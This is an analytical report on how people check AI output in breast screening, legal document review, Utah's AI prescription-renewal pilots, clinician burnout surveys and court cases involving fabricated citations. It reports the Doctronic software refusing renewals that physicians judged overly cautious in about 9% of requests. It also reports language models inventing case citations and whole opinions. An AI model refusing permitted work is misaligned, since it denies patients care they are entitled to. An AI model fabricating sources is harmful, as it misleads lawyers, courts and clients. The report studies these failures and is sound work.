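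The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported reading was worse than double reading by more than a margin fixed in advance, and it was not. The 12% difference in favour of AI could easily be chance, although ecancer describes it as a reduction. The same report adds that women in the AI group were less likely to be diagnosed with an aggressive or advanced cancer in the following two years.

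The AI group had about 74 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer afterwards. Many of the remaining 63 would presumably have been found at the next screening, in which case the women gained an earlier diagnosis. Others may be cancers that would never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours the first explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but the same pattern would be expected if some of the tumours were growing too slowly to matter.

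The same doubt applies to sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening picks up. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and most of that gain comes from the extra cancers found. Specificity, the share of healthy women the programme correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates.

The important result for selective review is that interval cancers, a sign of missed cancers, did not measurably increase when nine women in ten had one reader instead of two. But the trial also gave the remaining reader decision support, which may have helped them find cancers that two unaided readers would have overlooked. This could have hidden a loss from removing the second reader. A hospital that used the risk scores only to cut readings, without the decision support, could not count on the same result.

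Radiologists in PRAIM found 17.6% more cancers with AI (interval 5.7% to 30.8%), after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, and recalled about as many women as before. They chose when to use the software, which may explain some of the gain.

Programmes could remove more of the human reading. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval 0% to 9% more), and AI alone found 2% fewer (7% fewer to 4% more). A programme that left its lowest-risk scans entirely to software would also save the last human reading of those scans. It could then detect a fault only through interval cancers, which take up to two years to appear.

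### Documents that no lawyer reads

In a large lawsuit, each side has to hand over the relevant documents it holds, which can mean searching millions of emails. In technology-assisted review, lawyers start by marking some documents as relevant or irrelevant. Software learns from these decisions which words and patterns indicate relevance, and ranks the remaining documents. The lawyers then read from the top of the ranking, and the software improves the order with each decision. The lawyers stop when relevant documents become scarce, and nobody reads the rest.

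To find out what they missed, the lawyers read a random sample of the discarded pile. Suppose they have discarded 1,000,000 documents, draw 1,500 and find none relevant. If a share q of the pile were relevant, the chance of drawing 1,500 irrelevant documents in a row would be

(1 − q)^1500

This chance falls to 5% when q is about 0.2%. The lawyers can therefore be 95% confident that at most 0.2% of the pile, about 2,000 documents, is relevant. (Dividing 3 by the sample size gives almost the same limit.) If they have already found 18,000 relevant documents, there are at most about 20,000 in all, so they have found at least about 90%.

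At 50 documents an hour, reading the sample takes 30 hours, and reading the whole pile would take 20,000. The lawyers also had to read the top of the ranking. If they read 40,000 documents to find the 18,000, that took 800 hours, so the complete job took 830 hours instead of 20,800, a saving of 96%.

The guarantee depends on the size of the pile as well as the sample. If the same 1,500 documents came from a pile of 10 million, the 0.2% limit would allow for up to 20,000 missed documents, and the lawyers could claim only that they had recovered at least 47% of the relevant ones. The guarantee also weakens quickly if the sample contains relevant documents. If three of the 1,500 were relevant, the estimate for the pile of a million would be about 2,000 missed documents, but the upper limit would be about 5,200 and the guaranteed recovery 78%.

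#### How accurate the reviewers are

The calculation assumes that the lawyers who read the sample recognise relevant documents. Research on human review gives reason to doubt this. In a 1985 experiment, David Blair and M. E. Maron studied lawyers who searched about 40,000 documents from a case over a train accident. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but sampling showed they had found about 20%.

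Those lawyers were using keyword searches, but reading every document doesn't solve the problem either. Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot (2010) had two new teams re-read 5,000 documents from a finished review for a telecoms merger. Each team marked as relevant only about half of the documents that the original reviewers had marked. Some of that disagreement must come from different views of what counts as relevant rather than from oversights, and a second review isn't enough to tell the two apart.

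Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack (2011) compared full manual review with technology-assisted review on a shared test set. The manual reviewers found 59% of the relevant documents on average, while the technology-assisted teams found 77% with people reading only 1.9% of the collection. Grossman and Cormack picked some of the strongest technology-assisted entries, several from Cormack's own university, so an ordinary firm might not do as well. The result still undermines the assumption that reading every document is the safe choice.

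If the lawyers who read the sample recognised only six in ten relevant documents, finding none in 1,500 would mean the pile could hold up to about 3,300 rather than 2,000, and the guaranteed recovery would be 84%. Reviewers are also prone to miss relevant documents in such a sample, because it contains so few. A firm could test its reviewers by mixing in documents it knows to be relevant and counting how many they catch.

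#### Language models as reviewers

A language model can judge documents from a written description of the case, without thousands of examples from lawyers. Early studies found mixed results. Eugene Yang, Sean MacAvaney and colleagues (2022) tested BERT, a small early language model, in simulated reviews. It cut reading by 10% to 15% on news articles, but older, simpler software did better on a politician's emails, which are closer to what lawyers search. Sumit Pai and colleagues (2023) found that freely available models sorted documents less accurately than commercial ones when given only a prompt, but often more accurately after training on examples from the particular topic.

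These models are far weaker than current ones, so both studies probably understate what a model can do now. A firm can test its tool on its own documents with 30 hours of sampling, so it doesn't need to rely on published studies. Lawyers should read the sample themselves, because a model that wrongly discarded an email would probably repeat the mistake when checking the sample, and the check would miss the error.

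### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has tried to move from full to partial review in stages. A state programme lets companies test AI under temporary exemptions from certain rules, and Doctronic has used it since January 2026 to offer prescription renewals for $4. A chatbot confirms through a national pharmacy database that the patient has a valid prescription, asks about her medical history, and approves the renewal or passes her to a doctor. The service covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The software may not start a new drug, alter a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

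The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases of review. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, the prescription goes out at once and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards. In the third, physicians check only a random sample. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the first phase covers 250 requests in each group of drugs and the second covers the next 1,000. Deseret News (2026) counts nine such groups, which makes at least 2,250 checks in the first phase, but Healthesystems describes that phase as covering 250 patients in total.

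#### What happened

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results, which came from Doctronic's own physicians. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. Doctronic's better-known figure of 97% counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it, so the second review could only raise the figure.

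The software declined to renew in the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those decisions overly cautious. Overly cautious decisions therefore made up about 9% of all requests, and doubtful approvals about 6%. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could tune the system to approve more. This would send fewer patients to a doctor unnecessarily, but it could also let through more renewals that a doctor would have questioned.

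After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase. Between January and September it received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to state data reported by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER and cited by Nonalgorithmic. If the thresholds count completed renewals, at most two of the nine drug groups could have reached 250. Reviewers flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both physicians disagreed with the AI. If they reviewed 600 renewals, that is about one in 46. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's figures for the state.

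During the pilot's first phase, a physician reads every case and sometimes two do, so patients may save a trip but doctors save little time. The pilot therefore offers almost no evidence on partial review and none on the time it saves. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported no robust evidence of benefit, because the state had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

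The thresholds are also low for ruling out uncommon harms. Doctronic says that there have been no adverse events. By the lawyers' rule of dividing 3 by the sample size, 600 renewals without an adverse event are still compatible with harm in one renewal out of 200. In one group of drugs, 250 renewals without one rule out only harms more common than about one in 83. Both figures assume that somebody notices the harm, but a patient whose thyroid dose has been wrong for months may never connect the problem with a chatbot.

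### Rare harms

A sample can accurately estimate the rate of a common error and still miss a rare one. If the litigators' million discarded documents include a single memo that would decide the case, a sample of 1,500 has a 0.15% chance of containing it. In prescribing, if one renewal in a thousand is dangerous and physicians check a random 10% of 10,000 renewals, nine of the ten dangerous renewals will go unchecked on average, and there is about a 35% chance that the sample contains none of them. Checks made after a renewal is issued also come too late for a patient who has already taken the tablets.

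Full review also misses errors. In the experiment with planted errors in replies to patients, physicians who read every draft missed two-thirds of them. At that rate, reviewers would stop three or four of the ten dangerous renewals but would have to read 9,000 more cases. Whether that is worthwhile depends on L, the loss from a missed error.

Selective review is much easier to defend for some treatments than for others. Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in October in which AI prescribes eight acne creams and gels. Physicians check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before release, the next 400 patients' in weekly batches after release, and at least 10% of prescriptions each month from then on, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Finding no harm in the first 500 patients would still be consistent with harm in one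 patient out of 167. For these acne treatments the likely harm is redness or peeling, but the same record would be far too little evidence for a heart-failure drug.

Programmes can also concentrate their checks where errors are likely, as MASAI did by keeping two readers for high-risk scans. This works only if the software can recognise the risk. Some of the drugs on Doctronic's list, including a thyroid hormone and a heart-failure treatment, need blood tests for safe use, and the public documents don't show that the system has access to the results. Researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, write that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see". A random sample, read by someone with the full medical record, would expose errors caused by such missing data, which a risk score could not.

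### The loss of a personal review

A programme can do better on average and still leave some people worse off. In MASAI, some women whose scans went to one reader probably had a cancer that a second reader would have spotted, though at least as many other women had a cancer caught because of the new arrangement. Using two readers per scan is also a form of rationing, since a third would find more cancers but no programme routinely pays for one. Seen that way, AI changes who gets a second reading, basing the choice on risk.

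The loss is harder to measure with prescriptions because a renewal is sometimes the only time a doctor thinks about the patient. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their condition has changed. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That answered the objection only for the first phase, and the board was concerned that the software would eventually act without such a check.

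Doctronic's proposal, part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. For many patients, it argues, the alternative to the chatbot is a renewal that a clinician signs quickly or a gap in treatment. The pilot also requires regular evaluation by a physician and lets patients and pharmacists ask for a human review. The argument about access is persuasive, but the clinician who signs quickly usually works at a practice that holds the patient's records. In May, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require Doctronic to have access to those records too.

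According to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, August AI will run another renewal pilot and has agreed to closer links with electronic health records, a list of drugs graded by risk, and third-party evaluation.

### Who is liable

When a physician wrongly renews a drug, the patient can complain about a named person with a licence and an insurer. When an automated system does so, responsibility may fall on the developer, a contracted physician who reviewed earlier cases, the state agency, the pharmacy or the patient who accepted the terms of service. Nonalgorithmic, citing the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article, reports that those terms deny any physician–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration.

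Utah's agreement also weakens the incentive to check. Each renewal carries a prescriber's name, but the state's licensing division has agreed not to discipline prescribers who only lend their names and rely on the software. In the theory of verification, the threat of discipline makes supervisors bear some of the consequences of the errors they miss. Under this agreement, only the company might bear them.

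Under the agreement, patients keep every legal remedy against Doctronic, and the company is fully responsible for monitoring the service. Doctronic has also bought malpractice insurance that holds the software to a physician's standard, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Patients may find it easier to recover money from an insured company than from a single doctor, although arbitration and a cap on damages would limit the amount.

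Courts have not worked out how to divide the blame, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet", says Michelle Mello, a law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

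## Questionnaires on workload, fatigue and burnout

A screening programme can count the readings it no longer needs, but researchers have to ask the remaining readers how tired they are. The 21 studies that Gong and colleagues reviewed, from seven countries, all used an established workload or burnout questionnaire. Thirteen tested AI scribes, three tested alerts or other decision support, three tested tools for radiologists, and one tested drafted replies to patients. The remaining study tested a smartphone app meant to relieve nurses' burnout, so it involved no supervision.

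### Pooled results for AI scribes

Gong and colleagues combined results only for scribes, because the studies of other tools differed too much. The table shows the average difference a scribe made.

| Outcome | Studies | Average change | 95% confidence interval | Prediction interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 2 | −1.29 SD | −2.16 to −0.42 | – | Moderate |
| Time pressure | 2 | −1.46 SD | −2.81 to −0.11 | – | Low |
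| Mental demand | 2 | −1.29 SD | −3.64 to 1.07 | – | Very low |
| Documentation time | 2 | −0.24 SD | −1.10 to 0.61 | – | Low |
| Work exhaustion | 3 | −0.35 points | −0.58 to −0.12 | −1.03 to 0.33 | Low |
| Burnout | 3 | Odds ratio 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.86 | 0.06 to 3.82 | Low |

(SD is the standard deviation, which describes how widely scores vary.)

Across two studies, effort and time pressure fell by more than a standard deviation, a very large change. In the larger one, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025), clinicians' ratings of effort fell from 7.31 to 4.71 out of 10.

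Mental demand fell by as much as effort on average, but the size of the fall differed between the two studies, and the interval includes zero. The interval for documentation time also includes zero. Gong and colleagues chose a cautious method, which makes an interval from two studies about 6.5 times as wide as the conventional method does. With the conventional method, all four of the two-study results would have been significant. The results for mental demand and documentation time are therefore uncertain, but they don't show that scribes make no difference.

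#### What the prediction intervals mean

An odds ratio of 0.47 means that the odds of reporting burnout roughly halved. If half the doctors in a clinic reported burnout before, the average effect would lower that share to about a third. The prediction interval for a new setting runs from 0.06 to 3.82, so burnout in the same clinic could fall as low as 6% or rise as high as 79%.

Because this interval includes 1, the value for no effect, we can't rule out from three studies that a scribe would have no effect on burnout in the next hospital, or make it worse. Burnout did fall in all three. For work exhaustion, the studies agreed so closely that the method estimated no variation between them. The prediction interval is still three times as wide as the confidence interval, because the standard formula multiplies the uncertainty by 12.7 for a prediction from three studies and by only 4.3 for an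 estimate of their average. A few more studies with the same result would make the interval much narrower.

The exhaustion figure also combines results for different tools and different measures. One of its three studies tested GPT-4's drafted replies to patients, although the review describes every pooled result as coming from scribes. Another, the Wisconsin trial, used a score that combines exhaustion with detachment from other people.

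#### How certain the evidence is

Gong and colleagues rated the evidence with GRADE, a standard system whose ratings run from high to very low and are lowered for problems such as bias, imprecision and conflicting results. They rated the evidence that scribes reduce cognitive workload as moderate, and the evidence on burnout and documentation time as low. The evidence on how imaging tools and alerts affect workload was rated very low. The imaging studies were small and had conflicting results, and one used a custom scale with 12 trainees in Zambia. Results in the decision-support studies ranged from a large fall in mental demand to the rise in workload that followed the sepsis alert in Atlanta.

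The moderate grade looks generous. Of the three workload results in the table, only effort received it, and both studies behind that result lacked a control group. Gong and colleagues justify the grade partly by citing the two randomised trials, but neither trial contributed data to the pooled workload scores.

They also report that scribes cut workload scores by 24 to 40 points, far more than the 10 points they treat as meaningful on a 100-point scale. The 40 apparently comes from the UCLA trial of DAX, which found a fall of 39.9 points on a scale that runs to 400. That equals about 10 points out of 100, so the fall in the best randomised evidence is only about the size they treat as meaningful.

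### Weaknesses in the scribe studies

The three studies behind the burnout result compared the same clinicians before and after they got a scribe, with no control group. Most of the research covers Abridge or DAX Copilot, and most studies followed volunteers for a few months at most. Gong and colleagues suspect that studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Only four of the 21 studies had a registered protocol, and without one researchers can more easily change their measures after seeing the results.

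The effort and time-pressure results come from two studies of Abridge. One took place at Sutter Health, a Californian health system that has invested in Abridge, and many of its participants were clinicians chosen as champions of the tool. Its lead author also co-wrote the other study. The results are therefore less independent than those of two separate studies would normally be, though this doesn't make them wrong.

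Olson and colleagues surveyed clinicians at six health systems. Burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. The review wrongly lists this interval as three to six months. The paper reports the change as 74% lower odds, which sounds larger than a fall of about a quarter. Only 272 of the 451 people who enrolled completed both surveys. The fall amounts to about 24 people, so it would look different if the clinicians who didn't reply were those who disliked the scribe. One author worked for Abridge, but the two researchers who analysed the data took no money from the company and registered their plan in advance.

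Other studies have found weaker effects on burnout. In Hawaii, the number of clinicians reporting it fell from 47 to 40 out of 79, a change that Harvey and colleagues found was not statistically significant. Their test treated the before and after answers as coming from different people, so it could easily have missed a real change. The fall of nine percentage points is also compatible with the 13-point fall in Olson's study. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, a review of six studies, found consistent savings in documentation time but no change in burnout. The difference between the reviews shows how much their conclusions depend on which few studies they include.

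### Why clinicians feel better while saving only minutes

*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* reports that gains in well-being are consistent across American studies, while time savings vary widely. The Hawaiian clinicians rated mental demand 46% lower with the scribe, effort 44% lower and time pressure 58% lower. Even among the heaviest users, logged time on notes fell by only 21%.

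Some clinicians probably overestimate the time they save. Clinicians in Olson's study estimated that they saved about 11 minutes of after-hours note-writing per working day. The paper also cites logs of a different scribe, in which after-hours work fell by about 5 minutes a day after three months, with no significant fall after 180 days. But overestimation can't fully explain why Olson's clinicians rated their task load 37% lower, because even 11 minutes is a small saving.

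#### Attention and effort

A doctor who doesn't have to type can look at the patient. In Olson's study, agreement with the statement "I'm able to give patients my undivided attention during the encounter" rose from 6.51 to 8.56 out of 10. The Hawaiian clinicians gave similar answers, but their patients' ratings barely changed. Among patients of heavy users, the share who said that the clinician had definitely listened carefully went from 92.6% to 93.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Such high initial scores left little room for improvement. Doctors may also have listened well before but found it tiring to type at the same time.

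Writing a note may take more effort than correcting one. Olson and colleagues cite a study of 37 primary care physicians whose odds of burnout fell by 85% after they got remote human scribes. The study ran in 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic was also affecting burnout, but it suggests that much of the relief comes from handing over the writing, whether to a person or to software.

The questionnaires could exaggerate this relief because their questions cover the work the scribe took over. Olson's clinicians rated how mentally demanding it was "to write your notes" and how rushed their note-writing was. A doctor who has almost stopped writing notes could honestly give low ratings and still find it hard to check the scribe's drafts. Gong and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't show whether AI reduces clinicians' mental burden or moves it from writing to checking, because no study in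 their review measured verification burden or automation bias with a validated instrument. Adding the same questions about reviewing the draft would be an easy way to start finding out.

#### Expectation and self-selection

The design of Olson's study could have encouraged favourable ratings from clinicians who hoped the scribe would work. The follow-up questions began with "With Abridge", the vendor sent out the surveys at five of the six health systems, and the answers were not anonymous. Expectation may also explain some of the relief that DAX users at UCLA felt without a measurable time saving. However, the relief did not fade during the 24-week Wisconsin trial, which suggests that it was not mostly due to novelty.

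Self-selection probably inflates the results of studies without controls. In one such study, 48 physicians who used DAX Copilot rated their workload 24 points lower on a 100-point scale. In a randomized trial of the same product at UCLA, the difference was equivalent to about 10 points. The questionnaires weren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the scribe accounted for well under half of the improvement in the uncontrolled study. Clinicians may also volunteer when they are at their busiest, and some would have felt better a few months later anyway.

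The Chinese survey of radiologists gives another reason to be cautious about results from volunteers. *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (Liu, Ding et al., 2024) found that the odds of burnout were 17% higher among radiologists who used AI regularly, and 39% higher among those who used it consistently, than among those who rarely or never did. The link was not significant among radiologists who viewed AI favourably, who are also the most likely to join a scribe pilot. A hospital that makes a tool compulsory will also give it to staff who view AI less favourably. But burnout may itself make radiologists dislike AI, along with most other parts of their work.

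### General practitioners in the UK

*Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 British general practitioners. Of these, 141 were using an AI scribe, mostly Heidi Health, which hardly appears in the American research. Among the users, 70% reported a lower cognitive load during consultations, 28% no change and 2% a higher load. Most users (80%) also said documentation took less time.

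Unusually, the survey also asked about checking. About a third of the users (32%) reported finding errors often or always, and 14% rated the errors as significant to critical. Asked how many notes they corrected, 41% said nearly all and 16% said one in ten or fewer. Even with the smallest possible overlap between the doctors who corrected nearly all their notes and those who reported spending less time on documentation, 29 of the 141 did both. Frequent correction therefore doesn't cancel the benefit, at least as the doctors see it.

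But doctors can report only the errors they notice, so those who check least may also report the fewest. Errors came up most often when several people were in the room, when the patient had a complicated history, and when the patient's first language wasn't English. A doctor with many such patients would have more to check than average.

The survey put its main questions only to current users, which left out doctors who had tried a scribe and given up. Blease and colleagues also warn of a halo effect, in which people who like a technology overrate its performance. The responses are better evidence of how satisfied users work than of what the average practice would gain.

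### Lawyers and judges

No survey appears to measure how long lawyers or judges spend checking AI output, or how much stress and fatigue it causes them. Legal surveys mostly cover who uses AI and whether they trust it. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* (2026) reports 94% adoption among 543 legal professionals in the UK and rising concern about inaccurate output, but LexisNexis sells legal AI. Bloomberg Law's *Workload & Hours Survey 2026* (2026) covers 1,400 American attorneys, and its listed topics are pay, retention, billable hours and stretched resources. Lawyers who bill by the hour already record their time, so a firm could measure the time they spend on verification by giving it a separate billing code.

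Claims about how AI affects lawyers' well-being conflict. *Is AI Killing Lawyer Burnout—And Also Their Jobs?* (Brown, 2025) describes a recent survey in which lawyers reported less burnout as AI took over routine tasks and eased deadlines. *Burnout 2.0*, an opinion piece in the ABA Journal, argues that AI speeds up the pressures that already exhaust lawyers. Both could be right, since a tool can make each task easier while clients come to expect the work sooner.

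LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that more than 60% of responding federal judges had used generative AI in their judicial work, but fewer than one in four did so weekly or daily. Only 112 of the 502 judges approached replied. The study itself, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley and Linna, 2026), found the judges equally divided between optimism and concern about AI in the judiciary.

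A smaller survey of judges in San Diego County had a response rate of 10% to 12%. Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* reports that several judges who had tried AI stopped using it after it produced inaccurate information. These judges may have decided that checking the output took more work than AI saved. A survey of current users would miss them, just as the British survey missed doctors who had abandoned their scribes.

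*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that, among 380 Indian law students, those who had come across invented citations said they verified more often. The students weren't timed or observed, and careful students are more likely to discover a fake citation, so the habit of checking may have come before the experience.

#### Fatigue across office work

The survey that comes closest to measuring lawyers' fatigue is Boston Consulting Group's survey of 1,488 American workers. Those whose AI use required a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting generated text, reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload (Rogelberg, *'AI brain fry' is real*, 2026). According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of AI users said they had experienced the fatigue that the researchers call "AI brain fry".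 In legal departments, the share was 6%.

The legal figure is reassuring but weak evidence, because a survey of many occupations probably includes few legal staff. Legal departments may also run fewer AI tools at once than marketing departments, where the share was 26%. All the answers are self-reported, and the firm sells advice on AI projects.

The survey also found that people who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had 15% lower burnout scores. The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* explains this by distinguishing emotional exhaustion, which AI might relieve, from mental fatigue, which it might cause. Similarly, an AI scribe that removes an hour of evening typing could lower a doctor's burnout score, even if reading twenty drafts a day leaves her mentally tired by five o'clock.

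### Oversight as a job

Most questionnaires ask people how they feel about a tool. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) studied how people felt about the work of checking an AI's output over three months. In a statistics course at a German university, eight tutors reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to read at least five conversations a week and give feedback on what the assistant should have done differently. The tutors did this as batch review, after the students had received the answers.

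The tutors called the work "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore". The workload was manageable and they had plenty of freedom in how they did the work, but it bothered them that the conversations were repetitive and that they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. One tutor objected that the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job is to help students. Another described correcting the assistant as "a dopamine hit".

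In the ninth week, the researchers changed the software so that tutors could filter the conversations and choose which to review, share interesting ones with each other, and receive comments on their feedback. They also rewrote the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' earlier feedback. The tutors liked the filter because it let them concentrate on the conversations they found most stimulating, and most reported a stronger sense of mastery. They still wanted to see the effects of their corrections more often. They also noticed that they had criticised the assistant in one conversation for something they wanted in another. The software changes couldn't fix this inconsistency, because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave.

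The eight student tutors read only a few chats a week, far less than a physician signing notes or a lawyer checking a brief, and the stakes were lower. But some of their complaints probably apply to doctors and lawyers too. A doctor sees her correction in the note she signs, but if the scribe makes the same mistake the next morning, she has little reason to feel that correcting it was worthwhile.

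*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier workshops by the same group, in which experts in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI that graded tests. Many checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each, so the exercise itself caused some of the frustration. Participants were happier when they looked for the AI's known weaknesses, judged borderline cases or picked tests that were enjoyable to grade.

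Letting experts choose which cases to check might therefore make oversight quicker and less dull, but it could also leave errors in the tedious cases they skip. A random sample would probably include some of those cases, so part of the work would still be dull.

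## Court and insurer records of checking that failed

Few professionals would admit in a survey that they had signed something without reading it, but some cases come to light in judges' rulings and lawsuits against insurers. These records show what a supervisor skipped and who bore the consequences, often in more detail than a research trial can. They can't show how often checking works, because a false citation that a lawyer deletes before filing never appears in court records.

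### Counting fabricated citations

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, the best-known list of AI errors in court. It includes rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, usually fake citations. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the list had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. It had 1,455 in total on 17 May, so it grew by about five a day, though Charlotin may have added some older rulings in that time.

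In the Princeton study *Who Checks the Citations*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. Their count includes Charlotin's data, so the two totals overlap.

Most of the American cases involve people representing themselves, with no expert supervisor. Vaquill counted 885 such entries and 587 for lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

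That rise doesn't prove that lawyers have become more careless, since more of them now use AI and judges have learned to look for fake cases. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents lawyers file. If American lawyers filed 100,000 in 2026, 361 failures would be one in 277, and if they filed a million, one in 2,770. Neither rate would include fakes that nobody noticed.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether better models would solve the problem. They gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up the roughly 8,000 resulting citations. The early GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations and the best 2024 version of GPT-4o fabricated 1.23%, but the share rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The documents averaged about 11 citations, so if errors fall at random, about one document in eight would contain at least one fake at the lowest rate,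 and about half would at the GPT-5.1 rate.

These were the default models for ChatGPT's free users, and all are now old, so the rates may not apply to current tools. The study also found that newer models cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. That finding may stay relevant longer than the rates.

### How the checks failed

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, two lawyers used ChatGPT to answer an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim. They said their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted the text of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

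The lawyers had relied on the tool to confirm its own output and had only a partial legal database to check it against. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith, fined them and their firm $5,000, and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided on 3 June 2026, lawyers before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, filed a motion to correct their errors without disclosing that they had used AI. Vaquill reports that the court fined them $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months and imposed a two-year certification requirement on their firm. The judges wrote that lighter sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologised. The Fifth Circuit made a similar comment in February when it fined another lawyer $2,500. Sanctions also depend on what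 the lawyer did afterwards, so their size is a poor measure of how badly the checking failed.

Lawyers in an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, removed the fake cases from their brief but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported. The judge called this a coverup. It is also an example of checking whether cases exist but not whether the law is right. The case produced the largest sum for an American lawyer on Charlotin's list, $110,204.38, though the list combines fines with awards of the other side's legal fees.

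The output of specialist tools still needs checking. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, the lawyer had used CoCounsel, a product from the company behind Westlaw. The Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

The Western Australian Court of Appeal dealt with fictitious authorities a month before the *Mata* ruling. In *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions*, a man without a lawyer asked the court to move his criminal case to another state. The judges found that the cases he cited did not exist, and suspected that he had used a program such as ChatGPT. They dismissed his appeal because it had no merit, but did not penalise him. Because he had no lawyer to check the citations before filing, the judges did the first check themselves.

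Confirming that a case exists can be easy where the law is free to read. Liu and colleagues cite an Ontario tribunal's 2025 statement that it takes only "a simple search on CanLII", Canada's free public database. American courts can't assume the check is that easy, because the free American collections are incomplete.

#### Time pressure

The published summaries of these rulings don't mention deadlines, but Liu and colleagues list three other American cases, the latest from February 2026, in which lawyers gave lack of time as a reason for not checking AI-generated citations carefully. Lawyers facing sanctions have a motive to blame their workload, and judges can't easily verify the excuse. It is still plausible, because a lawyer with a drafting tool can start a brief the night before it is due and generate thirty citations without having time to read them.

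### Costs passed to judges and opponents

When a lawyer files a document without checking it, someone else has to check it. *AI Debt* (2026), a preprint, compares unchecked AI output to a loan. The person who produces it saves time now, but the work of fixing it grows and often falls to someone else, such as a judge, client or colleague. The paper offers a framework and reviews evidence, but doesn't measure the hours lost.

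According to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned in January that fake citations waste the time and money of the other side and the court, and can harm the reputation of judges credited with bogus opinions.

In the earlier example of a brief with thirty citations, a lawyer who skips the check saves five hours. If the opposing lawyer and a judge's clerk then each do the check, they spend ten hours in total, a net loss of five. The loss is smaller if the cases are real, since both would have read them anyway to answer or decide the motion, and larger if they are fake, since fake cases take longer to rule out and may lead to a hearing.

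Penalties make the lawyer responsible bear only part of this cost. Vaquill found that 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers listed a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. If a lawyer on a fixed fee values her time at $300 an hour, skipping a five-hour check saves her $1,500. A $3,000 fine then makes checking worthwhile only if she thinks she is at least 50% likely to be fined for skipping it. A suspension or a public ruling would matter more to her than the fine. Charlotin told AFP that the credibility of a lawyer who is caught is "in tatters", even though some still win because they were right about the law.

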